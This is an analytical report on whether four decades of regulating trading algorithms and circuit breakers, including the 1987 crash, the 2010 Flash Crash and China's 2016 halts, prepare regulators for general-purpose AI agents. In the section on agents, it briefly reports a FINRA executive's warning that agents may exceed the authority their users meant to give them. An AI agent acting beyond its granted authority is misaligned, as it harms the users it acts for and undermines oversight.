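# Does regulating trading algorithms prepare regulators for general-purpose AI agents?

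## What regulators oversee, and what it would mean for them to learn

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to decide or execute orders in a financial market. A trading algorithm works within a task its designers have fixed, such as buying a million shares over an afternoon without pushing up the price. *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (Galaz and Pierre, 2017) collects estimates that put these programs' share of US trading volume near zero in the mid-1990s and as high as 70 percent by 2011. Securities regulators have supervised automated trading for about four decades and have rewritten their rules after each major failure.

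A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually with a large language model at its core, that plans and acts through software tools across many kinds of task. In 2026 such agents began trading in the brokerage accounts of ordinary customers, and they also do many things outside finance. Regulators have dealt with narrow trading programs for forty years. Whether that experience has prepared them for general-purpose agents depends on what they were overseeing and on what it means for a public body to learn.

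### How an order reaches the market

FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025) describes what happens to an order to buy 25 shares. The order goes first to the customer's broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself. The broker's systems check that the order complies with the law and the firm's policies, then select where to execute it. The broker may fill the order itself or send it to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (a venue that brings buyers and sellers together without being an exchange), or to a wholesaler (a dealer that often fills orders from its own inventory). The customer gets an electronic confirmation, and the shares reach the account within one business day.

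*Executing an Order*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that brokers choose where to send customers' orders, although many customers believe they have a direct line to the market. Some dealers pay brokers for orders, perhaps a penny or more per share, which gives brokers a reason unrelated to the customer's price to prefer those dealers. The duty of "best execution" requires brokers to seek the best terms reasonably available. Countries differ on whether this duty is enough. Gensler (2021), then chair of the SEC, noted that the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia do not let brokers send retail orders to wholesalers in return for payment.

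Trading algorithms work at almost every point on this route. A broker's program chooses the venue. A pension fund's program cuts one large order into hundreds of small ones. A dealer's program posts and continually revises the prices at which the dealer will buy and sell. Galaz and Pierre describe other programs that scan interest rates, news and social media for faint signals, or that profit from small price differences between venues. Each trade may earn a fraction of a dollar, but a program can repeat it millions of times a day. By 2011 one firm had a chip that helped algorithms execute a trade in 740 nanoseconds. In April 2013 hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House, and automated selling briefly took $121 billion off the value of the S&P 500 share index.

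According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but studies suggest that some types of it make periods of stress worse. A regulator who watches markets only in normal conditions will therefore see mostly the benefits.

Which agency supervises a trade depends on the product. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026), the SEC oversees securities markets, including broker-dealers and the clearing agencies that settle trades, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, options on futures and swaps. The SEC therefore oversees a fund that tracks a share index, and the CFTC oversees a futures contract on the same index, although their prices move together within moments. In March 2026 the two agencies signed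 a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) to harmonise their work where their interests overlap, including on trading venues and clearinghouses.

The SEC and the CFTC leave most of the daily checking to industry bodies. The SEC oversees about 3,400 broker-dealers, 24 national exchanges and 103 alternative trading systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation*. For the brokers, it relies on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that it oversees. The National Futures Association plays a similar role in derivatives. In remarks carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, in May 2026, the CFTC's chairman defended this arrangement, saying that such bodies are closer to daily activity and see trends earlier. In the European Union, national authorities supervise firms and venues under common rules, and the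 European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises firms and venues.

What these bodies mostly supervise is firms, venues and people. They reach a program through whoever runs it.

### A trading algorithm beside a general-purpose agent

That method suits a program with one registered owner and one kind of output, but it suits an agent less well in five respects.

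| | Typical trading algorithm | Typical general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Sends, changes and cancels orders on the venues its firm has connected | Anything its tools allow: reading files, writing code, sending messages, paying bills, trading |
| Is behaviour fixed in code? | Largely; designers write the strategy and the limits, though some versions learn | No; it comes from a trained model and the user's instructions, and can differ from one run to the next |
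| Who built it | The trading firm or a specialist supplier | An AI developer, usually outside financial regulation, with tools from other companies |
| Who runs it | A professional firm, registered or trading through one that is | Anyone with an account, including a retail customer |
| How quickly an error shows | Often in seconds or minutes, as a strange price or a loss | At once, months later or never, depending on the task |

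The second row has drawn the most comment. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, describes agents as systems that pursue goals without predefined rules, and warns that they may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. The risks Ruppert lists include agents that exceed the authority their user meant to give them, and chains of reasoning too long for anyone to trace afterwards. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more sharply, contrasting a classical trading system, which executes a predetermined strategy, with an agentic one, which would watch the market, revise its strategy and coordinate with other agents to pursue an objective set by a human manager.

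The distinction is less sharp than that suggests. Aldridge and colleagues deliberately left fixed-strategy algorithms out of their survey, so part of the contrast comes from how they chose their material. Much of what they include is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a numerical reward. A trading program of this kind has a narrow task but no fixed behaviour, so it fits the left-hand column on four rows and is closer to the right-hand column on one.

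The last three rows may matter more to a regulator. When a trading firm writes and runs its own program, an investigator can go to that one firm and question people who know the code. With an agent, the developer knows the model, the customer knows the instruction, and perhaps nobody knows how the two combined. Errors can also take longer to find. The loss from a bad trade is measurable within moments, but an agent's misreading of a lease clause may go unnoticed until the lease ends.

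### Four parts of regulatory competence

A regulator is competent with a technology to the extent that it can see what happened, explain it, intervene in time, and find out whether its remedy worked. In practice, a regulator can have some of these abilities without the others. This report uses all four to assess every case from 1987 to 2026.

To see what happened in a market, regulators need records of who sent which order, when, and through whom. Explaining what happened takes more, since a complete list of a day's orders does not show why buyers disappeared at a particular minute. Explaining also has a political side. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations balance the need to agree on an interpretation of an event against the need to interpret it correctly. Exchanges, trading firms and two agencies may all accept an account of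 a crash that is wrong.

Galaz and Pierre conclude that information now flows through markets too fast for people to detect and respond to it, which makes it hard for officials to intervene in time. If they are right, much of the intervention has to be built into machines beforehand, as a limit that blocks an oversized order or a switch that cancels all of a program's outstanding orders. Officials then make their decision when the limit is set, months or years before the emergency.

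The fourth ability, checking the remedy, is the easiest to neglect because nobody has a reason to check when markets are calm. Without it, regulators can use the other three and still confidently make one mistake after another. Argyris (1982) argues in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it must also be able to know when it cannot do so.

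### How organisations learn, and how they mislearn

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as learning by turning inferences from history into routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. A routine preserves a lesson after the people who learned it have left, but without the history behind it. A young examiner can therefore enforce an order limit for years without knowing which disaster led to it, or whether the conditions behind that disaster still hold. Organisations also find it harder to recall routines they seldom use, which is a problem for procedures meant for a crash.

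The most useful distinction in this literature is between single-loop and double-loop learning, which Argyris illustrates with a thermostat. In single-loop learning, errors are corrected without anyone re-examining the goal, as when a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees. Double-loop learning happens when someone asks whether 68 is the right setting, or whether temperature is the right thing to control. In *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön define double-loop learning as learning that changes the values behind a course of action as well as the strategy. The same distinction applies to circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across a whole market when an index falls by a set percentage. A regulator who lowers the percentage after finding that a halt came too late has done single-loop learning, while one who asks whether a halt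 calms sellers at all has begun double-loop learning.

In Argyris's experience, most organisations manage single-loop learning but suppress double-loop learning. He describes a newspaper whose senior managers, caught up in win-lose rivalries, insisted that a tighter financial information system would fix the problems. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden inside the new system and more difficult to raise than before. This is one consultant's anecdote, but it bears directly on regulators, whose most common response to failure is to demand more data.

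People can also learn false lessons from experience. In Levitt and March's account, superstitious learning occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but misjudge how their actions affected the outcome. It is especially likely in good times, when only an exceptionally bad routine would visibly fail. Suppose a regulator adopts a circuit breaker after a crash and ten calm years follow. Officials may credit the rule for the calm, even if no index ever fell far enough to trigger it.

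In a competency trap, by contrast, the organisation has real skill, but in an inferior method. That skill produces decent results, so the organisation never gets enough practice with a better method to benefit from it. Investigators who have become quick at reconstructing a trading day from each broker's separate files will find a single shared database slow and expensive at first, and may keep refining the old method for years.

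*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) describes how an organisation can develop something close to what this report calls false confidence, a belief in one's readiness that exceeds what past experience supports. Experience raises both competence, meaning a grasp of which actions cause which results, and confidence in that competence. When confidence grows faster with experience than competence does, the organisation is in what Zollo calls a confidence trap. The danger is greatest where outcomes are hard to measure, because people then judge their skill by how much experience they have.

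Zollo tested the idea on mergers between US banks. Acquisitions performed worse when managers rated their earlier ones as more successful, and this effect grew as they did more deals. The first result could arise regardless of what managers believe, since an unusually good deal tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, but that does not easily explain why the effect grew with experience. A more varied stock of past deals weakened the effect, as did the habit of analysing deals and writing the lessons down. Regulators see far fewer crashes than a busy bank sees mergers, but their outcomes are at least as hard to measure, since nobody can observe a crash that a rule prevented.

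The small number of crashes makes learning from them difficult. Regulators cannot rerun the crash of October 1987 with a different rule in place, nor the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share indices fell by more than 5 percent and rebounded within about half an hour. March and colleagues review two ways of learning more from rare events: experiencing them more richly, and simulating experience that never occurred. A market regulator could reconstruct a single afternoon order by order from several points of view, or replay it with the trading halt set at a different level. But Levitt and March point out that hypothetical histories introduce their own errors, and that disputes over liability make real ones harder to interpret. They also warn that an organisation that makes frequent small changes may alter a situation before understanding it, and so drift at random. This is one reason the pace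 of a technology's release affects what a regulator can learn from it.

Regulators' prior beliefs also affect whether they learn. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* says that people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. An agency that believes it solved its problem after the last crash is badly placed to study the next one.

### Near and far transfer

Even a sound lesson about one technology may not help with another. Psychologists have studied the equivalent question in individuals for over a century. They call it transfer, the use in one setting of something learned in another. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) distinguish near transfer, between very similar settings, from far transfer, between settings that seem remote from each other. Price bands, for example, are moving ranges outside which a security may not trade. Extending them from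 company shares to exchange-traded funds would be near transfer, since both trade on the same venues in the same way. The idea behind the bands is that a system should stop when its output leaves the normal range. Applying that idea to an agent that negotiates contracts would be far transfer. Contract negotiations have no quoted price to mark the normal range, so somebody would have to define that range.

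The record for far transfer is poor. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike compared pupils who had studied Latin with pupils who had not, and found no advantage in their other subjects. Later experiments on whether learning to program improves general problem-solving also had mostly disappointing results. In a more encouraging result, people who had solved one puzzle usually failed to notice that a second had the same logical structure under a different story, but they could use what they knew once someone pointed out the connection. Perkins and Salomon conclude that far transfer can happen when people deliberately work out the principle behind a success and look for other places where it holds. They also describe negative transfer, in which old learning interferes with new learning, though they think it usually causes trouble only in the early stages of a new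 field. Regulators of AI agents may spend most of their time in those early stages because the technology changes every few months.

Psychologists have not settled whether people apply what they learn in one setting to a very different one, which they call far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes the long stalemate to comparisons between unlike cases. It proposes nine dimensions along which two settings can differ, so there is no single answer to whether far transfer occurs. The research also concerns pupils and experimental subjects more than regulatory agencies. It is most useful to regulators as a source of questions, chiefly about which features two settings share.

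### Two rival answers

One view is that regulating narrow systems builds skills that carry over to general-purpose agents. A regulator that has dealt with trading algorithms has faced machines that act faster than their supervisors, owners who did not foresee what their programs would do, and failures that spread from one firm to another. It has had to learn to demand records, set limits in advance and hold a named firm responsible. These practices do not depend on the product being a share. Regulators also have a varied set of failures to learn from and a habit of writing long reports about them, the two things that weakened the confidence trap among Zollo's banks. The law gives some support too. Ruppert notes that FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral and that they continue to apply when firms use generative AI. That support is limited, because a rule can apply to an agent's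 conduct without giving anyone the means to detect a breach.

The opposing answer is that experience with narrow systems teaches habits that fail when the technology changes. Aldridge and colleagues call agentic AI a "discontinuous shift" in how financial markets operate, one that demands new theory and new methods. If they are right, an agency's skill at reconstructing orders and tuning price limits can lead it into a competency trap. Its staff will look for harm in the order flow, where they have always found it, and miss the damage an agent does through an email or a misread instruction. Forty years of apparent success would increase the danger by raising confidence in methods still untested on the new systems.

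The two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about what regulators learned from it. Lessons about the details of orders, prices and milliseconds will be of little use outside trading, but lessons about how to build records, set limits and test remedies might apply to general-purpose agents. Market history offers a partial test because trading technology has changed several times. If a lesson from one failure did not help regulators with the next failure in the same markets, there is little reason to expect it to help with agents outside them. Even when a lesson did help, there is still the harder question of which part of it helped.

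## Market-wide trading halts, from the 1987 crash to China in 2016

Regulators have had several chances to check how well market-wide circuit breakers work. US exchanges adopted them a year after the crash of October 1987. They halted trading in New York in 1997 and 2020, and a Chinese version lasted four trading days in January 2016. Their history begins with a trading strategy called portfolio insurance.

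### A formula that sells as prices fall

Portfolio insurance appealed to pension funds and other large investors that wanted the gains from shares but could not accept losses beyond a certain point. The manager sets a floor for the portfolio's value and moves money between shares and cash by formula. In a simplified version, a portfolio worth 100 has a floor of 80, which leaves a cushion of 20. The formula allows the fund to hold four times its cushion in shares, so it holds 80 in shares and 20 in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth 72 and the portfolio 92. The cushion is now 12, the formula allows only 48 in shares, and the manager must sell 24. If prices fall by another 10 percent, the manager must sell another 14.4.

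This works well enough for one fund in a large market, provided the manager can sell as prices fall. A fall of 25 percent with no chance to trade would use up the whole cushion. When many funds follow similar formulas, each fund's sales lower the prices that the other funds' formulas respond to.

Most portfolio insurers in 1987 sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Their selling spread to the stock market through traders called index arbitrageurs. Whenever futures became cheaper than the underlying shares, these traders bought the futures and sold the shares, which brought the two prices back together.

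### The crash and the Brady report

The most detailed official account of the 1987 crash is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report after the task force's chairman, the investment banker Nicholas Brady. In 60 days, the task force's staff assembled databases of individual transactions and spoke to hundreds of market participants.

Disappointing trade figures and a tax bill aimed at corporate takeovers set off the first selling on Wednesday 14 October, and by Friday evening the market had fallen about 10 percent. Portfolio insurers were then managing between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after such a fall, so the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see the backlog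 and sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

On Monday 19 October, so many sell orders were waiting that many stocks opened up to an hour late. One institution sold 13 batches of shares worth nearly $100 million each. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion of stock, over 40 percent of the volume not traded by the exchange's own market makers. After about two o'clock, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system drove away many arbitrageurs, and futures fell far below the value of the shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average closed down 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The main index future fell 29 percent, enough to take the portfolio in the example below its floor if its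 manager had been unable to sell.

The task force thought the financial system came closest to breaking down around midday on Tuesday. Rumours spread that clearinghouses, which guarantee trades, were failing, and two investment banks waited until late afternoon for payments of about $1.5 billion. Exchanges suspended trading at different times. When the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading index futures at 12:15, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, and after futures reopened it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Prices finally turned around because many large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

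Brady's group concluded that shares, options and index futures were in effect one market, although exchanges and regulators treated them as several. It recommended putting one agency in charge of issues that cut across them and suggested the Federal Reserve. It also wanted unified clearing, consistent rules on collateral, records showing which customer had made each trade, and coordinated circuit breakers. It argued for the breakers on the grounds that trading had halted anyway, because systems jammed and stocks failed to open. A planned halt would give firms time to check that everyone could pay and give buyers time to appear. It would also remind investors that nobody can sell huge amounts quickly, which might discourage strategies that depend on doing so.

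Analysts disagreed from the start about much of what caused the crash. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash* contrasted the SEC staff's relatively restrained proposals with Brady's. By September there were so many conflicting analyses that SEC commissioner Grundfest (1988) circulated a bibliography of them in *October 19*, which referred to *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

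The Brady report's own figures give some reason to doubt how much of the crash portfolio insurers caused. On the Monday, they accounted for roughly $6 billion of about $41 billion traded in shares and futures, and mutual funds outsold them on the New York Stock Exchange. London share prices had fallen 10 percent by midday there, before New York opened. The task force could reply that a modest amount of selling has a large effect when the sellers ignore price and everyone knows they have more to sell. This explains the speed of the fall well, but it does not show how far prices would have fallen without the insurers.

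The case for a trading halt did not depend on what had caused the crash, because markets had run out of buyers regardless. But the level at which to halt trading was still a matter of judgement. In testimony in June 1988, Gould (1988) warned that limits narrow enough to cause frequent shutdowns would defeat their own purpose.

### Thresholds that shrank by themselves

In October 1988 the exchanges adopted rules to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those drops equaled 12 and 19 percent of the index at the time. The interagency group that had proposed the thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those percentages.

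Share prices then rose for years while the thresholds stayed the same. According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the SEC and the CFTC were concerned about this by 1995. By July 1996, 250 points was only 4.5 percent of the index. In November it was 4.1 percent, and the SEC was asking the exchanges for thresholds that only declines of "historic proportions" would reach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, which were still far smaller percentages of the index than the original thresholds had been.

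On 27 October 1997, amid turmoil in Asian markets, the Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54 percent. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. The index reached the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, so late in the day that the market stayed shut. The Dow recovered more than half its loss the next day.

SEC staff interviewed the most active brokers and fund companies, all of which said the first threshold was too low. The market had fallen by that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and trading had been orderly before the halt. Most firms had waited for the halt to end.

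The second halt may have involved a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell as a halt approaches and so bring it closer. Nearly all the firms believed they had seen this effect. Large US stocks had fallen by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning and 0.03 percent a minute before the first halt, but they fell by 0.10 percent a minute after trading resumed, and trading costs rose too. The SEC staff would not draw a firm conclusion from a single event. The evidence was weaker for the first halt. The Dow had come within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 but then gained about 70 points, and volume did not surge before the halt.

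They also found that firms using quantitative trading programs had not sold faster as the halts approached. The firms had never built halts into their models and could not add them in an afternoon. Only traders who anticipate a halt can rush to sell before it, so the same safeguard may have different effects as trading programs change.

Six months later the exchanges replaced the fixed point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, converted into points each quarter. They also relaxed the afternoon rules so that the market could usually close normally. The change was sensible but late. Two years before the thresholds forced the market to close early, regulators had noticed that they represented smaller percentage falls as the market rose, and the rule's designers had foreseen this in 1988.

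### Four days in China

China's regulator proposed its own circuit breaker in September 2015, after a summer in which Shanghai's main index fell by more than 40 percent. GlobalCapital's *China can circuit-break its way back to order* reported the objection that China should not respond to state intervention in the stock market with more intervention, but expected the plan to work in the long run. The breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. According to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, a 5 percent move in either direction stopped trading in shares and derivatives for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

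The rule took effect at the start of 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent shortly after one in the afternoon, and soon after trading resumed its loss reached 7 percent. Traders told the Taipei Times (2016) that the halts had worked without major technical problems. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds in the morning. The German broadcaster DW reported that the index reached the second threshold one minute after the first halt. Xie and He reported 13 minutes of trading in the whole day.

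The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) suspended the breaker that night. In a statement carried in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect" that led investors to sell as the index neared a threshold. The CSRC had hoped the breaker would give investors time to cool off and dampen swings from automated trading. *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism* (Jackson 2016) reported that the index dipped the next day and then closed about 2 percent higher. One day's rebound after a steep fall is weak evidence about the breaker, though it does show that the market could trade without it.

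Later research mostly supports the regulator's admission. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustments and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines the separate daily limits on individual Chinese shares. For a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse, the pull of that limit was, by one measure, six times as strong when the whole index was within 3 percent of a halt. This is suggestive, but a few rising shares may not represent the many that were falling, and researchers still disagree about whether the market-wide thresholds also pulled prices toward them.

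### Why a halt might attract prices

Investors rushing to sell before a halt is one possible mechanism. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found another that does not require panic. They modeled a stock market mathematically, with investors who anticipate a possible halt. According to MIT Sloan, they compared the market with and without a circuit breaker to isolate the breaker's effect. With the breaker, share prices were generally lower, and as the price approached the threshold for a halt, volatility rose sharply and trading increased.

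An investor who has bought shares with borrowed money shows how this can happen. While the market is open, the investor can tolerate some losses because selling is always possible. During a halt, the investor cannot sell but still owes the loan. The investor therefore wants to sell some shares before a halt, to buyers who are likely to value them less. Near the threshold, even minor news changes the odds of a halt, so it moves the price more than it would farther away. These larger swings make the price more likely to reach the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that the breaker's presence raises the chance of triggering it.

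This differs from the CSRC's claim. According to an abstract of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), returns near the threshold drift upwards on average, while the risk of a sharp drop grows. The price reaches the threshold through wider swings rather than a steady slide. A researcher who looks only for a wave of selling could miss this kind of magnet effect.

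Chen and his co-authors report that market data support the model's predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading usefully shares risk and how much is irrational speculation. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a second model that also produces a magnet effect, and proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level.

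### March 2020

By 2020 the US thresholds had changed again, because the Dow fell about 9 percent in the Flash Crash of 2010 without reaching the 10 percent threshold. After that crash, regulators approved price bands for single securities and new market-wide thresholds, set at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the S&P 500's previous close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

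As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, triggering a trading halt each time. The exchanges and FINRA reviewed the four halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The index fell further after each halt, and was down as much as 12.18 percent on 16 March, but it never reached the 13 percent decline that would have triggered a second halt. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

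It also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back, and after the four halts it settled at levels with no obvious connection to either threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied the same events using detailed trading data and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

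These findings are evidence against a rush to trade before the halts, but March 2020 was a poor test of the magnet effect. The halt came within six minutes of the opening bell on 9 and 12 March, and after one second on 16 March. Index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5 percent on all three days, and traders had almost no time to react as prices approached the threshold. Prices fell gradually before the halt only on 18 March, over about two hours.

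The evidence that the halts calmed the market has a similar weakness. The Working Group found that price swings after each halt soon settled to a level similar to that on other days in the same turbulent weeks. But prices usually swing most just after the open, so some of that calm would have come anyway. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later. Both studies came from bodies that represent exchanges, which operate the halts. Chen, in the MIT Sloan article, asked whether it was necessary "to pause the market so frequently" during a major fundamental shock. The evidence does establish that the halt mechanism worked and that trading resumed in an orderly way.

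### What China copied and left out

China adopted the basic design of the American circuit breaker, in which a set move in an index triggers a short pause and a larger move closes the market early, but it spaced the thresholds differently.

| Rules | First halt | Second halt | Close for the day | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None | No halts |
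| US, 1997 | 350 points (4.54% on the day) | 550 points (about 7%) | 550 points, if reached late in the day | Market closed early on 27 October 1997 |
| US, 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | No halt in May 2010, after a fall of about 9% |
| US, from 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | Four halts in March 2020 |
| China, 2016 | 5% | None | 7% | Market closed early on 4 and 7 January 2016 |

When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do so at once. When US trading resumed after the first halts in March 2020, the market had to fall another six points to trigger a second pause, which would last only 15 minutes. If a 7 percent fall had closed the US market for the day, as it did in China, investors would have been unable to trade for almost the whole session on three of the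 four days. They would also have missed the recovery on 18 March, when the index finished only 5.2 percent down.

China's thresholds were close to the percentage falls that had triggered New York's early close in 1997. The SEC staff had published an account of that failure in 1998, and anyone who had read it could have recognised the same design in China's rules. The thresholds were also low for a market that had just been through such a volatile summer. In the United States, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent below the previous day's close only 16 times since 1962, counting the four days in March.

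The spacing of the thresholds is a better explanation than the kind of investor, which some critics blamed. The spacing would have given even a calm professional a reason to sell early. DW quoted the view that China should not have used a tool from a mature market, and individuals do dominate trading there. But if Chen and his colleagues are right, a halt is most useful where much of the trading is irrational speculation.

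American exchanges had also practised, running industry-wide tests four times a year. On each of the four days in March, staff from the exchanges and agencies were on a shared call before the index had fallen 7 percent. But the futures market, which Brady had wanted to coordinate with the stock market, still depended on that call. CME staff halted index futures by hand, about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the delays.

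The halt was moved from one stock market to another, about as similar a setting as a rule can be moved to, and it still failed. The case fits Levitt and March's point about routines that survive without their history, because the rule was easy to copy but the reasons for its numbers were in a staff report about a single afternoon in 1997.

American officials nearly made the opposite mistake by weakening their own circuit breakers. In July 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China's experience as evidence that circuit breakers attract selling, and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7 percent back to 10. The Working Group reconsidered the idea after March 2020 and rejected it, and its one member who had also sat on the subcommittee agreed.

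## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the price bands that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Shares in some large companies traded for a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9 percent, and after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 percent fall would have halted trading. Over the next four years, regulators and exchanges introduced price bands, a second kind of limit that applies to one security at a time. The bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when they stopped trading 1,278 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds.

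### Twenty minutes of selling

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the official documents, most importantly the joint findings that CFTC and SEC staff released on 30 September 2010. According to those findings, worries about Greek debt had already pushed the Dow down about 2.5 percent by 2:30 p.m. The buy orders waiting in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, had also shrunk by more than half since the morning.

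At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held against a further fall. NBC5 reported that an internal document from CME, the exchange where the contract trades, identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of similar size.

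A target of 9 percent is less cautious than it sounds, because volume counts every trade, including those between traders who want to resell a contract immediately. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total. Buyers might keep the contracts it sells, or each of those contracts might change hands ten times within the minute, counting the algorithm's sale.

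| Minute | Contracts sold if buyers keep them | Contracts sold if each changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,095 |
| 5 | 989 | 3,686 |

By the fifth minute, the algorithm in the right-hand column is selling nearly four times as fast, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts. Its sales would eventually level off at 9,000 a minute. If each contract changed hands twelve times, its sales would keep growing, because every contract sold would add more than one contract to the next minute's sales.

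The real market was less tidy, but volume did surge. CME Group reported that 73,880 E-Mini contracts traded between 2:30 and 2:35, and 276,094 between 2:45 and 2:50. A seller trading 9 percent of volume would have sold about 6,600 contracts in the first period and about 24,800 in the second.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that trade within fractions of a second, and they try to hold few contracts at any time. They soon began selling what they had bought, and from 2:41 through 2:44 the E-Mini fell about 3 percent. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The joint report called this a "hot potato" effect.

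At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Trading resumed at a price of 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1097, even though the fund's algorithm was still selling. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, though one episode cannot prove it. Traders could not see the halt coming, so they had little chance to rush to sell before it.

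The pause covered one contract on one exchange. In the stock market, many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices had moved too far, and people had to decide whether to restart them. The New York Stock Exchange could switch a share from automatic to slower manual trading, but Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, point out that other venues kept trading the same share. Many sell orders therefore reached stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that dealers posted only because they had to quote something.

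According to SEC testimony five days later, Procter & Gamble's shares fell about 37 percent, and more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds briefly lost over half their value. Moise and Flaherty report that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all of these trades, but a purchase at 59 percent below the 2:40 price still stood. Nobody could have known the cut-off while trading, so firms had one more reason to stay out of the market.

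### Finding the seller and explaining the crash

Regulators found the large seller within days. On 11 May Gensler, then CFTC chairman, told Congress that one seller had accounted for about 9 percent of E-Mini volume during the sell-off, and that nothing suggested wrongdoing. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) a week later. On 24 May, according to FIA's *Special Report* (2010), the staff still had not identified the exact causes. The final report on the half hour of trading came out at the end of September, almost five months after the crash.

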